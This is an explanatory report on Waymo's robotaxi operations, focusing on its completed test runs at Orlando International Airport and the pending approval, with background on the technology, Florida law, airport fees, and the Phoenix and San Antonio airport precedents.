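# Waymo's test runs at Orlando International Airport and its 2028 target for Toronto

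## How Waymo's cars drive and how the company opens a new area

Waymo, a driverless taxi company, has finished test runs to and from Orlando International Airport and is waiting for airport officials' final approval to carry passengers there, according to WFTV's *Waymo completes test runs at Orlando International Airport* (2026), a local television report of 9 November. The company's target for Toronto is 2028, according to Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld's *À bord d’un Waymo à Las Vegas* (2026), an account of several rides in Waymo's cars that the Quebec car site Ecolo Auto published a day earlier.

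Waymo follows the same process in both cities but is much further along in Orlando, where it already carries passengers and wants to add the airport. In Toronto, it was only preparing to map the streets in October, as Vorano reported in *Waymo to map Toronto ahead of planned 2028 robotaxi launch* (2026).

### Who owns Waymo and how large it is

Waymo began in 2009 and is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It runs robotaxis, which are driverless taxis that passengers hail by app. Alphabet is not Waymo's only source of funding. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, describes a $16 billion funding round in February 2026 and a first loan, of $5 billion, in October. Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of a division called Other Bets, which lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

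On 30 October 2026, Waymo's own map showed 15 American cities in service and 15 more as next. Press counts vary slightly with the date and with how a city is defined. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 on 2 September. In February, the company said it served six metropolitan areas and that its new funding would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo. Growth from six to 15 is fast but well short of that plan, unless a city counts from the day the first test cars arrive, which is unclear from Hong's account.

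Waymo reported more than 400,000 weekly rides in February and more than half a million in mid-November. Most are in California, where state data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If the national total was already near half a million in September, cities outside California together had roughly 150,000 rides a week, so a newer market such as Orlando is still a small part of the business.

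*California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that a software recall Waymo filed after May 2026 covered 3,871 vehicles, which is the closest figure to a fleet count. The number on the road in December may well be higher, because the company has opened several cities since the recall.

### A trip from booking to kerb

Much as with Uber, the passenger enters a destination in the Waymo app and sees the price before confirming, as Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld did in Las Vegas. The trip must start and end inside the service area, the mapped zone where Waymo picks up and drops off riders. The car that arrived in Las Vegas was an Ojai, Waymo's electric minivan, which has a platform from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr and carries up to four passengers.

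The Waymo Driver, the company's name for its combined sensors, computers and software, drives the minivan. Waymo fits the same system to different vehicles. The white Jaguar I-Pace that many people associate with robotaxis uses the fifth generation, and the Ojai uses the sixth. The number of cameras fell from 29 on the Jaguar to 13 in the newer generation, which also has four lidars and six radars, according to AI Magazine's *How Waymo’s technology works* (2025). Waymo (2026) attributes the reduction to sharper, 17-megapixel cameras, fewer of which are needed to cover the same surroundings.

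Each type of sensor makes up for a weakness in the others. Cameras register colour and lettering, so the system needs them to read traffic lights and road signs, but they depend on outside light and a clean lens. Lidar emits its own light as laser pulses and times their return. Half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance. A pulse takes about two millionths of a second to return from an object 300 metres away, the range Waymo gives for its sensors on its Toronto page. Millions of these measurements form a three-dimensional picture of the street. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Microphones on the roof pick up sirens and the direction they come from, often before the emergency vehicle is in view.

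The software then works out the car's position on the road by matching what the sensors detect against a detailed map. Waymo prepares this map in advance, with lane markings, stop signs, kerbs and crossings. Satellite positioning alone is not enough, because the signal fades among tall buildings or under a roof. The map also means the software does not have to work out the permanent layout of every junction each time.

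The car relies on its sensors to detect anything that moves or was recently placed on the road. The software sorts the objects around the car into pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles, construction and so on, and predicts several paths that each road user might take next. The predictions differ by type because, for example, a cyclist can swerve around a pothole in a way that a bus cannot. The software then uses the map, the objects and their likely paths to plan the car's own lane, speed and steering. It repeats this cycle continuously because a prediction about a pedestrian is soon out of date.

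That account follows Waymo's own description of its technology, which explains the purpose of each part but gives no failure rates. Roadworks are one known weak point. They change the road after Waymo has mapped it, so the sensors and software have to override the map. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into active work zones.

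The last few metres of a trip pose a separate problem, because the point a passenger marks in the app may be a bus stop, a driveway or a lane of moving traffic. The software has to find a place nearby where the car can legally pull over, and the passenger may have to walk a little. A robotaxi has less room to improvise than a human taxi driver, who can find a spot at a glance and sometimes breaks a minor rule to stop there. In Las Vegas, the Ojai had the most trouble in the car park at its destination.

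### What remote staff can do

When a scene is too unclear for the software to interpret, such as cones that point two ways or a lorry half blocking a lane, the car can send a request to remote assistance staff, who look at images from its cameras and reply. They can confirm that a road is closed, tell the car which lane to use, or propose a path around an obstacle. The car drives itself throughout, and its software checks the advice against what the sensors detect and can reject it.

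Waymo's remote staff advise the car's software but do not drive the car, so a weak phone connection does not leave it without a driver. They are not a substitute for a person ready to brake, because they mostly step in when the software registers that something is unclear. If it misreads a scene without registering a problem, the car may send no request at all. If advice does not get a stuck car moving, Waymo has to send someone, and the car stays where it stopped until that person arrives.

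### Level 4 and its limits

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road the whole time. Most systems that carmakers sell today are level 2. At level 3, the human may look away but must take over when the car gives a warning. A level 4 system does all the driving within set conditions, and if something breaks, it must bring the car to a safe stop without help from anyone inside. A level 5 system would do the same on any road and in any weather that a human driver could manage.

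Waymo's service is at level 4. Much of the duplicate hardware in its cars is there because they must be able to stop safely. A second computer runs in the background and can stop the car if the main one fails. The steering and brakes also have backups, with independent power supplies.

The "set conditions" matter more for Orlando and Toronto. Engineers call them the operational design domain, and for a robotaxi they are mainly location, road type and weather. Location is the simplest condition. There is no service outside the mapped service area, even on streets that are easy to drive.

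The types of road Waymo's cars use can change from one month to the next. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, stopped them in May 2026, brought them back in late July and has now stopped them again. California's order took effect on 11 November and applies only in that state, but Popa reports that Waymo paused freeway rides in every market. Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026) still described them as paused on 30 November. The cars are the same ones that used freeways in October, but a regulator and the company have narrowed the conditions in which they operate. A passenger whose quickest route runs along a freeway now gets a slower trip or none.

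Weather is the most important condition for Toronto. Waymo said in February that its sixth-generation system would let it move into places with extreme winter weather, and the hardware includes cleaning systems for the cameras and radar software meant for snow. Waymo is more cautious on its Toronto page, where it describes a system it is still building to operate in diverse conditions. Most of the cities where it has long experience have mild winters, so the more than 450 million driverless kilometres advertised on the same page are weaker evidence of how its cars would handle a Toronto winter than they appear.

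### From the first map to an open service

Waymo opens a new area in stages, and the order is fairly constant even though the pace is not.

Before Waymo starts service in a new area, employees drive the routes by hand so that the sensors can record every street for the map. The drives also give the company examples of how local people handle particular roads. Then the system drives while a safety driver, a trained employee, sits at the wheel ready to take over. When Waymo judges the results good enough, it removes the safety driver and begins driverless testing. Until this step, Waymo is testing level 4 software but not operating at level 4, because a human can still step in if the car makes a mistake. In July 2026 Waymo was about to begin driverless testing in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, as Holt reported in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (2026).

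The first passengers are usually employees. When the sixth-generation system went driverless on the Ojai in February, only Waymo's staff and their guests could ride. Waymo then invites members of the public who have signed up, which lets it limit demand to what its cars can serve. Finally, anyone with the app can order a ride.

In some places, a government decision comes between the stages. For example, *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) reported the final approval for service in San Diego on 21 August, and invited riders began to get access less than two weeks later.

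The dates for five cities show how much the pace varies. They are the dates of announcements or press reports, so the changes on the street may have happened slightly earlier or later.

| City | Safety drivers to leave the cars | Invited riders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | By February 2026 | From February 2026 | 4 August 2026 |
| San Diego | Announced by 8 July 2026 | From 2 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
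| Tampa | Announced by 8 July 2026 | From 2 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 |
| Denver | Announced by 8 July 2026 | From 2 September 2026 | Not part of the October opening |
| Las Vegas | Announced by 8 July 2026 | By early November 2026 | Still by invitation on 8 November 2026 |

A city's current stage is a poor guide to when it will reach the next one. San Diego and Tampa went from the July announcement to an open service in 14 weeks. Dallas spent about six months in the invitation stage alone, during which nearly 150,000 people from its interest list rode. Las Vegas started at the same time as San Diego but was still at the invitation stage in November.

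After Waymo opens a service to everyone, it still has to expand the service area, which is often small at first. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo set out in late October to add that area across five markets, including Orlando, within about a week. Coverage on Orlando's east side nearly doubled.

### Why an airport needs its own permission

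An airport can be closed to robotaxis even if it is near their service area and they can drive its roads. On ordinary streets, a robotaxi company answers mainly to the state, but the roads in front of a terminal belong to the airport's operator, usually a city department or a public authority. In Orlando, the operator is the Greater Orlando Aviation Authority. The operator decides which taxis, shuttles and ride-hailing companies may do business at the airport, and issues permits that typically set where a company's cars may pick up and wait and what the company pays for each visit. An operator that is not satisfied can refuse access or restrict the cars to a remote car park.

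Terminal kerbs call for care because they are among the most crowded places where a taxi has to stop. Cars pull in and out without much warning, passengers step into the road with luggage, and police officers or traffic staff wave on anyone who lingers. These gestures are harder for software to interpret than a traffic light. A car that hesitates for a minute in the morning rush can hold up a whole lane, rather than the one or two people it would annoy on a side street. Empty cars add to the crowding because they take up as much of the road as full ones, and Hubbard found that Waymo drives nearly half its miles in California without a passenger.

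So Waymo tests at terminals separately, and an airport can open long after its city or on the same day. Waymo announced on 4 August that anyone could now ride in Dallas, while its cars were still doing driverless tests at the terminals of Love Field, one of the city's airports (*From the road*, 2026). On 14 October, it opened San Antonio to everyone, including San Antonio International Airport (*From the road*, 2026). The Dallas announcement also included plans for driverless tests on freeways so that passengers could reach Love Field efficiently, but three months after that announcement Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere.

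## The Orlando airport test runs and the approval still to come

WFTV's three-sentence report of 9 November says only that Waymo's test runs at Orlando International Airport (MCO) were successful, that approval is pending, and that the testing came weeks after the company extended its street service to several neighbourhoods, including College Park, Lake Como, Belle Isle and Pine Castle.

Waymo is the only source for the claim that the runs succeeded, and WFTV gave no measure of success, such as how often a safety driver took over or how long the cars stood at the kerb. The station did not attribute its sentence about approval or quote anyone from the airport. Riders cannot book the trip yet, although a line under the headline refers to an expanded "service range", which could suggest that they can.

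WFTV also did not report the number of runs, their dates, the roads the cars took, the terminals they visited, whether anyone sat at the wheel, or when the airport will decide. A thousand runs would be much stronger evidence than ten, although even a thousand without a crash would prove little about rare crashes. If the testing began after the expansion of 27 October, all of it took place within 13 days. But the phrase "weeks after" may describe only the timing of the news, in which case Waymo could have started much earlier.

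The most important unknown about the Orlando runs is whether anyone was in the driver's seat. Waymo uses "fully autonomous" to mean that no human specialist is behind the wheel, and in August it used those words for its tests at the terminals of Dallas Love Field. WFTV did not describe the Orlando runs that way or in equivalent terms, so the cars may have been driverless or may all have had safety drivers. If they had safety drivers, Waymo would normally still have a stage of testing to complete before it carried the public, even with the airport's approval.

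The test route matters because Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets within days of the report. If the test cars reached the terminals by a freeway or toll road, passengers would for now have to take a route that the tests did not cover. The choice of terminal also matters. Terminals A and B share one building and Terminal C is separate, with its own approach roads, so good performance at one building is weak evidence of good performance at the other.

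No decision had become public by early December, and the Greater Orlando Aviation Authority had made no public statement about the tests. A wait of a few weeks does not suggest a problem. At San Francisco International Airport, about four months passed between the start of a pilot in September 2025 and the first selected passengers on 29 January 2026, according to SFO (2026).

### How the street service grew

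One of the first Waymo cars in Orlando, a white Jaguar covered in sensors, interrupted a press conference when it drove past Mayor Buddy Dyer's ribbon-cutting on Grand National Drive, two days after the company announced it was coming to the city. Dyer said in WFTV's *Autonomous taxi service Waymo begins touring Orlando’s streets* that Waymo goes into a city to "figure out how drivers drive, basically". The company was testing there by the summer of 2025, according to *Waymo Is Live in Orlando* by the travel blogger joeheg (2026).

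In November 2025, Waymo named Orlando as one of its next five cities, with Miami to come first, WFTV reported. By January its cars were driving around Orlando with nobody at the wheel. City Commissioner Shan Rose, quoted in ClickOrlando's *Driverless Waymo taxis could begin commercial service in Orlando soon* (2026), wanted residents to know this so that they would not call 911 when they saw one. She expected full service as early as March. Waymo began serving invited riders slightly before then and started full service slightly after.

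The invited riders got access on 24 February 2026, according to joeheg and most other sources, though Attractions Magazine's *Waymo in Orlando expands to 120 square miles, adds more attractions* (2026) gives the date as 23 February. Dyer took the first official ride in one of the electric Jaguars that then made up the local fleet, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo launches driverless ride service in Orlando*. The service ran around the clock across about 60 square miles, from just north of downtown to the hotels and attractions in the south-west.

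Waymo launched in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio on the same day, which brought its total to ten metropolitan areas. In the launch announcement, *Ready to Ride* (2026), co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. In mid-November it was reporting a little over half that number. Airports are an obvious source of the remaining rides, especially in Orlando, where the airport handled about 57 million passengers in 2024, many of them without a car.

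On 15 April, Waymo opened the Orlando service to everyone after a seven-week invitation stage. More than 60,000 people had ridden by then, according to ClickOrlando's *Waymo expands driverless ride-hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026). Waymo's *Florida’s New Way to Ride* (2026) gives a combined figure of over 150,000 for Orlando and Miami, so Miami accounted for the larger share.

Of the four cities that launched together, Orlando was the first to open fully. Dallas and Houston followed in August and San Antonio in October. Yet San Antonio got airport service on the day it opened, while Orlando still has none almost eight months after opening. The maturity of the street service therefore does not explain the wait at MCO.

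Waymo's Orlando service area covered 60 square miles in April, as ClickOrlando reported that month. A line under the article's headline wrongly gives the cars a "60-mile radius", which would cover more than 11,000 square miles and easily include the airport. At 60 square miles, Orlando was one of Waymo's smaller markets. Electrek (2026) put the company's total coverage in April at roughly 1,100 square miles, with about 315 in Phoenix alone. Waymo began a round of expansions in May with Miami and named Austin, Atlanta, Houston and the San Francisco Bay Area as next. It did not expand in Orlando until the autumn.

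The expansion on 27 October added 53 square miles, bringing the total to 120, according to Attractions Magazine. That implies 67 square miles beforehand, so either Waymo had added a little since April or the launch figure was approximate. Riders could now reach the Orlando Science Center, the Dr. Phillips Center for the Performing Arts and City Hall. The last two are downtown, which the service had supposedly covered since February. Waymo described the change there as "enhanced service", which suggests that its earlier coverage had gaps.

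Belle Isle and Pine Castle, the additions more relevant to the airport, lie a few miles north-west of the terminals, so the service area is now much closer to MCO than it was in the spring. A short extension along ordinary roads could connect it to the airport. Waymo did not mention the airport when it announced the October expansion.

Most recently, Waymo introduced accounts for teenagers in Orlando, as Greenberg (2026) reported on 3 December in *Orlando is now one of just 8 cities to launch Waymo*. Jones (2026) covered the same launch from Tampa in *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*. Waymo had already introduced these accounts in Phoenix and then in Nashville, where riders aged 13 to 17 can book a trip alone if their account is linked to that of a parent or guardian. Parents can follow the trip and receive the receipts, and specially trained support staff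 answer the teenagers' calls. The Orlando terms are presumably the same. Teenagers flying alone might want a ride to the airport, but the new accounts do not extend the service area.

### Why the airport stayed outside

In February, Ace wrote in *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Arrive in Orlando* that Waymo's map included Universal Orlando, parts of Walt Disney World and the airport. Inside the Magic's *Warning* (2026), also from February, lists the same three places in the same order, so it may repeat Ace's report.

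The evidence against the earlier reports is much stronger. At the launch, a Waymo representative told Attractions Magazine that the airport and Disney World were "important expansion areas", which would be an odd way to describe places already in service. Joeheg told travellers in February that they could not take a Waymo from MCO. In October, Attractions Magazine printed Waymo's own map of the enlarged area and said that both places were still outside it. The earlier reports may have mistaken places visible on a map for places inside the service zone. Passengers have never been able to book a Waymo to MCO.

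Even with airport approval, visitors staying at Disney World could not take a Waymo to their hotel, because it would still be outside the service area. Visitors staying on International Drive or near Universal could, provided that Waymo connected the airport to the rest of the service area.

In February there were two explanations for why Waymo did not serve the airport. Joeheg thought it was because Waymo's Orlando cars used only surface streets and stayed off Interstate 4 and all other freeways. The other explanation was that Waymo still needed the airport's permission. Joeheg also cited a WFTV report in which Waymo said it was working with the airport on future access.

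Waymo still seems to be limited to surface streets in Orlando. When it opened its service in Miami and Orlando to everyone in April, it began to introduce highway trips in Miami but announced none for Orlando. No later announcement appears to have changed that, and the November pause stopped freeway rides even in cities that had them.

But the road limit cannot be the whole explanation. Semoran Boulevard, a busy road with traffic lights, leads to the airport's northern entrance, so a car can get there without a freeway. From the tourist district, that route would be slower than the toll road that passes the airport, which would make the service harder to sell to people with flights to catch but would not prevent it. The test runs also show that Waymo's cars can reach the airport by some route. The only remaining step WFTV named is permission, which has been under discussion since at least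 February, more than eight months before the station reported the runs.

### What Florida law leaves to the airport

Florida places few requirements on companies that want to run driverless cars. The main rules are in section 316.85 of the state's statutes, published as the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024). A fully autonomous vehicle does not need a licensed human operator and may drive with nobody inside. While the automated system is on, it counts as the vehicle's operator under traffic law. A robotaxi network must follow the state rules for companies such as Uber and Lyft, except those that can apply only to a human driver, and carry the insurance that state law requires. The section does not require a company to get a special state permit before carrying passengers.

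Cities and counties have even less say. The state wants uniform rules, so local governments may not impose taxes, fees, or for-hire or other requirements on autonomous vehicles or the people who operate them. Dyer said in February that the city had worked with Waymo for several months before the launch. This no doubt helped, for example in preparing the police and the emergency call centre, but Orlando could not have made Waymo apply for a city taxi licence.

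Airports and seaports have a partial exception. They may charge a robotaxi company reasonable fees, as long as they are consistent with what similar services pay. They may also designate where cars wait, pick up passengers and carry out similar operations.

The exception does not explicitly allow airport operators to turn a company away. It would hardly be necessary unless the ban on local requirements otherwise applied to them, which suggests that the authority has limited room to refuse Waymo altogether. But the 2024 text does not settle the point. The authority controls the land and has to keep its roads safe and traffic moving, so a court might reasonably decide that access to airport property is a different matter from a rule about driverless cars.

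The airport has already been through a similar dispute. It kept out Uber and Lyft for years, until a state law ended the ban from 1 July 2017, as CBS News reported. The authority's board adopted new rules on 21 June that year, a month after the governor signed the law, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Officials Ease Restrictions at Orlando International Airport on Uber, Lyft* (2017). Uber still had to negotiate the details with airport staff and sign an operating agreement before its drivers could start.

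The 2017 case suggests that the approval Waymo needs is mostly about the terms of access, including who answers the phone when a car blocks a lane. The authority can take its time over those terms, and a company that wants a good working relationship with the airport has good reason to wait. WFTV mentioned only "airport officials", so it is unclear whether the board has to vote, as it did in 2017, or staff can sign an agreement themselves.

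### Fees, permits and pick-up places

In 2017, the authority set a fee of $5.80 for each passenger pick-up by an app-based car, then the highest at any airport in the country. It raised the fee to $7 in October 2023. Taxis paid $4, according to an early 2024 Florida Politics report on Uber's attempts to have the difference removed. At the time, Tampa's airport charged app-based cars $5 and Miami's charged $2.

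Uber's complaint was based on the 2017 law, which requires an airport's pick-up fees for app-based companies to be "consistent with" those for taxis. The authority maintained that $7 and $4 could be consistent because the services are different. Customers arrange an Uber in advance, while taxis wait for whoever turns up. Uber wanted the legislature to replace "consistent" with "same" or "identical".

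Kevin Thibault, the authority's chief executive, also pointed to Uber's success. By his figures, Uber had 80% of the market for hired cars at MCO and its trips had grown by 30% in a year. He argued that the fee was reasonable because it applied only to pick-ups, while some other airports also charged for drop-offs. Florida Politics noted that he gave no source for that comparison, and that a 2019 study for the city of Phoenix had found an average charge of $5.60 for pick-up and drop-off together. Thibault told Orlando Weekly that the parties had settled the matter in the 2017 operating agreement and that the authority would not renegotiate it.

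The same argument could arise with Waymo, since the law on driverless cars also uses the word "consistent". Under that law, the comparison is with companies that provide similar services. Waymo is much closer to Uber than to a taxi at a rank, because passengers book Waymo and Uber rides in advance through an app. By the authority's reasoning, Waymo would pay the higher rate, which was $7 in early 2024 and may have changed since.

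A fee of that size would add nearly 60% to a short ride with a fare of about $12, although Waymo could absorb part of it and the proportion would be smaller on a longer trip. Uber passengers pay the same kind of charge, so the fee would not put Waymo at a disadvantage against its main competitor. If the two fees were equal, the authority would lose nothing when a passenger switched from Uber to Waymo. It could lose income from parking and car hire, though, because a visitor who can rely on robotaxis may not rent a car.

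Cabs, limousines and shuttles that pick up passengers in Orlando, including at the airport, need city permits for both driver and vehicle. In 2025 a driver's permit cost $25 to apply for, and a vehicle permit cost $200 a year plus a one-time application fee of $250, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando International Airport cracking down on unpermitted drivers* (2025). App-based cars are covered through their company instead. The state ban on local for-hire requirements should also exempt Waymo from the city permits, so the approval that matters is the agreement with the airport.

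The authority enforces its rules. By the time of that report, it had issued 466 violation notices, against 185 in all of 2024, and had ordered 75 people off the property, up from 26. These were drivers who offered cheap rides without a permit, and there is no suggestion that Waymo has picked up anyone at the airport. But with this level of enforcement, a company could not expect to start a service at the terminals unnoticed.

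Passengers using Uber or Lyft go to Level 2 at Terminals A and B and to Level 6 at Terminal C, according to Disney Food Blog (2023). The blog warned that the ground transportation signs at A and B lead to Level 1, so people who follow them have to go back up with their luggage. The authority could send Waymo's passengers to the same places or give robotaxis a separate zone, as the Las Vegas airport did in October. At shared kerbs, Waymo's cars would have to deal with crowds of Uber drivers. A separate zone would be calmer but would probably mean a longer walk.

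The layout is also a technical challenge. Uber tells its drivers to drop passengers off at departures, so a car that brings one traveller and collects another has to change levels in between. Satellite positioning cannot reliably distinguish between two stacked roads, so Waymo's cars would have to rely on their map and sensors to determine which level they are on.

Human drivers may not loiter near the terminals, and those who idle at the kerb risk a citation. After a drop-off, they go to a waiting lot and queue for the next request, although Uber can offer them a new passenger on the way. Waymo would need an equivalent arrangement, because a robotaxi with no waiting space circles the airport empty or drives back to the city. It would also need an agreed procedure for a car that stops in the wrong place, because if the car is empty, a traffic officer may have to call Waymo instead of telling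 a driver to move.

### What the service is like, and the competition from Tesla

The one direct price comparison from Orlando covers only two trips. When the service opened to everyone in April, ClickOrlando reporter Alex Cook took a Waymo from Icon Park to SeaWorld for $11.80 and an Uber back for $8.98. Each trip took about 20 minutes. The Waymo cost 31% more, but a tip of less than $3 to the Uber driver would have closed the gap. Prices on both apps also change with demand, so two trips in opposite directions on one day are not enough to tell which is usually cheaper.

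Cook found the bigger difference in where the cars would stop. Waymo's app offered a choice of pick-up and drop-off points, and riders sometimes have to walk to one by following a blue line on the screen. The walk is a minor nuisance on a trip between two attractions, but it could decide which app a passenger with two suitcases opens. This is another reason the location of the pick-up zone at MCO matters. When Cook asked the Uber driver what he thought of Waymo, the driver said, "I hate them," because they were doing his job.

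Some reports of poor driving have come from the area around Universal Orlando. Attractions Magazine described two recent social media posts in its 27 October article. One concerned problems on a night of Halloween Horror Nights, Universal's autumn event, and the other appeared to show a Waymo entering a junction before its light turned green. The magazine's editor, Dani Meyering, also saw a Waymo near International Drive waiting at a red light almost two car lengths past the line. Waymo had not replied to the magazine's request for comment when the article was published.

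These are anecdotes, and only Meyering's comes from a named witness. They can't show whether Waymo's cars break such rules more often than local drivers do without a count of the cars' trips in the area. The event night is still relevant to the airport because the terminals are similarly crowded on a holiday weekend, and an airport official could reasonably ask Waymo what happened.

Waymo is also no longer the only driverless service in Orlando. In February, Tesla and Amazon were still testing in only a few cities, according to WUSF (2026). On 22 July, WFTV's *Tesla Robotaxi launches in Orlando* (2026) reported that Tesla had started a service in the city with nobody behind the wheel. Tesla's cars rely on cameras and onboard computers and don't use lidar, as Waymo's do. Tesla had also introduced the service in Miami, Tampa, Dallas and Houston.

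WFTV did not mention any plans by Tesla to serve the airport. If Tesla does apply, the state's rule on consistent fees would make it hard for the authority to reserve special terms for Waymo. Waymo's fees at MCO would be the obvious benchmark for Tesla's, so the authority has a reason to be careful with its first robotaxi agreement.

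## Airport service in Phoenix and San Antonio

Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport was the first airport Waymo served. Waymo took 27 months to go from its first employee trips there to terminal service open to anyone. The same process took about 11 months at San Antonio International Airport, nearly half of which Waymo lost to a suspension after a flood. City governments run both airports, but a separate authority runs Orlando International Airport (MCO), where WFTV reported that approval was still pending.

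### Phoenix: from a train station to the terminals

Waymo's employees started driving at Sky Harbor in May 2022. In early November, the company began selling rides between the airport and downtown Phoenix to selected members of the public it called Trusted Testers, with a safety driver still at the wheel. Waymo's *Making air travel more convenient at Phoenix Sky Harbor Airport* (2022) describes these as the industry's first paid trips to and from an airport.

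The cars also stopped short of the terminals, at the 44th Street station of the PHX Sky Train, a free train that takes about five minutes to reach them. The airport only had to find room at one station for about 18 trips a day that November. A car that stopped in the wrong place would hold up traffic outside the station rather than at the departures kerb. Passengers, however, had to change to a train with their luggage.

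The airport said at the time, in *Phoenix Sky Harbor is on track to be the first airport*, that the cars would later run without a safety driver and that the general public would then get access. Both changes came on 16 December 2022, about six weeks after the first paid trips. Mayor Kate Gallego rode to the station in a driverless car that day (Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport, 2022). Waymo also more than doubled its downtown service area and connected all of it to the airport (Waymo, 2022).

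City council members mostly welcomed the service as proof that Phoenix was innovative. Yassamin Ansari added that the fleet was electric, and Ann O'Brien credited the city's record as a good partner to businesses. These comments come from the airport's press releases, which were very unlikely to include criticism.

Within a year, Waymo had added a second Sky Train stop, at 24th Street, and was providing more than a thousand airport rides a week, according to the Queen Creek Sun Times. In mid-December 2023 it began serving the kerbs of Terminals 3 and 4, in the airport's busiest lanes, but only for selected riders and only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., when a hesitant car would delay fewer people. Waymo said it was still testing in a "very complex driving environment" (Ryan, 2023, *Waymo driverless vehicles starts overnight curbside service at Sky Harbor airport*).

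Waymo then introduced daytime service almost as it would in a new location, starting again with its own staff. Waymo (2024) announced in June that employees could use the terminal kerbs 24 hours a day. On 27 August 2024 the company gave everyone the same access and kept both Sky Train stops, according to The Copper Courier (2024). San Francisco International Airport later divided its pilot into three phases, which also began with testing.

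The terminal stop is on level 1, at the outer kerb by south door 8, according to the November 2025 version of Waymo's *Phoenix airport service*, a help page for riders. The stop is near arrivals, and passengers also use it for drop-offs. Airport rules let a car wait only four minutes for a pick-up, so a passenger who books before collecting their luggage could easily miss it. Passengers can use the Sky Train stations instead, 24 hours a day, but Waymo advises them to board the train before requesting a car.

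### Permits and fees at Sky Harbor

Arizona, like Florida, bars cities from regulating robotaxis but lets airports charge fees and choose pick-up places (FindLaw, *Arizona Revised Statutes Title 28. Transportation § 28-9706*, 2025). A difference in state law is therefore unlikely to explain why Phoenix has had robotaxis at its terminals for two years and Orlando has none.

Commercial passenger services at Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport need a two-year permit, which the airport can revoke. The airport's *Ground Transportation Permit Application Checklist* (2024) requires insurance, a vehicle list and vehicle registrations. Companies must also let the airport track each trip through a windscreen tag or a GPS feed. The checklist also requires a current list of drivers, so it was plainly written for services with human drivers.

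The airport has no separate fee for robotaxis. In November 2024, app-based companies such as Uber paid $5 for each pick-up and each drop-off. Other vehicles with up to eight seats paid $2.09, with a 40% discount for zero-emission vehicles that brought the fee for an electric car to about $1.25. At the 2024 rates, the 424,896 robotaxi trips that the airport counted in 2025 would have brought in about $2.1 million if Waymo paid the $5 fee, or about $530,000 if it paid the $1.25 fee.

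The $5 rate seems more likely, because Arizona also ties airport fees to what similar services pay, and Uber is the service most like Waymo. At that rate, a company would pay $10 in Phoenix for a drop-off and a later pick-up, compared with $7 for an app-based car at MCO in early 2024, when Orlando charged only for pick-ups.

### How many people use the Phoenix service

Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport publishes its own trip counts, so readers can check the service's growth without relying on Waymo. The airport's *Monthly Commercial Ground Transportation Report* (2026) starts the robotaxi count in October 2022. The count must include trips to the Sky Train stations, because those were the only stops in the first year.

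| Period | Robotaxi trips | Taxi trips | Uber, Lyft and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (robotaxis from October) | 1,609 | 372,058 | 4,213,070 |
| 2023 | 35,070 | 365,907 | 4,892,677 |
| 2024 | 169,904 | 339,022 | 5,328,921 |
| 2025 | 424,896 | 273,821 | 5,663,947 |
| January to July 2026 | 227,490 | 138,467 | 3,458,862 |

Robotaxis made more trips than taxis for the first time in December 2024. By July 2026 they were making more than twice as many trips as taxis, but only 6% of all commercial trips in the report. Robotaxis may have taken some of the taxis' customers, but Uber and its rivals probably took more. Between 2022 and 2025, Uber and its rivals added about 1.45 million trips a year, more than three times the robotaxis' total for 2025.

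The move to the terminal kerbs coincided with a rise in robotaxi trips from 12,897 in August 2024 to 28,009 in October. Autumn is busier for all services at Sky Harbor, but trips by Uber and similar services grew by only 31% over the same two months. Terminal stops are convenient for people with luggage. However, robotaxi trips had also grown by 83% between August and October 2023, before any terminal stop opened, so some of the 2024 increase would probably have happened anyway.

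Growth has since stalled. The total for the first seven months of 2026 was less than 1% higher than for the same months of 2025. January had less than half of December's trips, while March set a record of 46,446. The February figure looks like a copying error, because the airport lists the same number of trips, 22,013, for robotaxis and for taxis.

Robotaxis made 42,967 trips at Sky Harbor in October 2025, the month before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. An airport service can evidently attract many passengers using only surface streets, at least when the airport is as close to downtown as Sky Harbor.

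Since June 2026, riders in Phoenix have had to book through Waymo's own app because Uber stopped offering Waymo's cars there (Washenko, 2026, *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix*). Robotaxi trips at the airport rose by 8% from June to July, much as they had a year earlier, so the change has had no visible effect there.

The airport's report has no figures on complaints, crashes or blocked lanes. But the airport let Waymo move from a station to the terminals, and the service was still running at full scale in July 2026, which suggests any problems were tolerable. An incident count would be much better evidence, and officials in Orlando could presumably request one from their counterparts in Phoenix.

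### San Antonio: straight to the terminal

Waymo began testing on San Antonio's roads in May 2025 and started giving its employees rides there in November, according to CultureMap San Antonio. The first airport tests probably date from around then. Late that year, Waymo's Chris Bonelli told the San Antonio Report that driverless testing would begin within weeks and would include the airport. This was a plan, so the first run to a terminal may have come later. It could also have come earlier, because cars with safety drivers were already on the city's streets.

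When Waymo admitted its first invited riders in San Antonio on 24 February 2026, its cars did not serve the airport or use highways, according to Axios' *Waymo launches driverless car service in San Antonio* (2026). Waymo added the airport on 31 March. KSAT (2026) reported that Waymo called this the first fully autonomous airport service in Texas.

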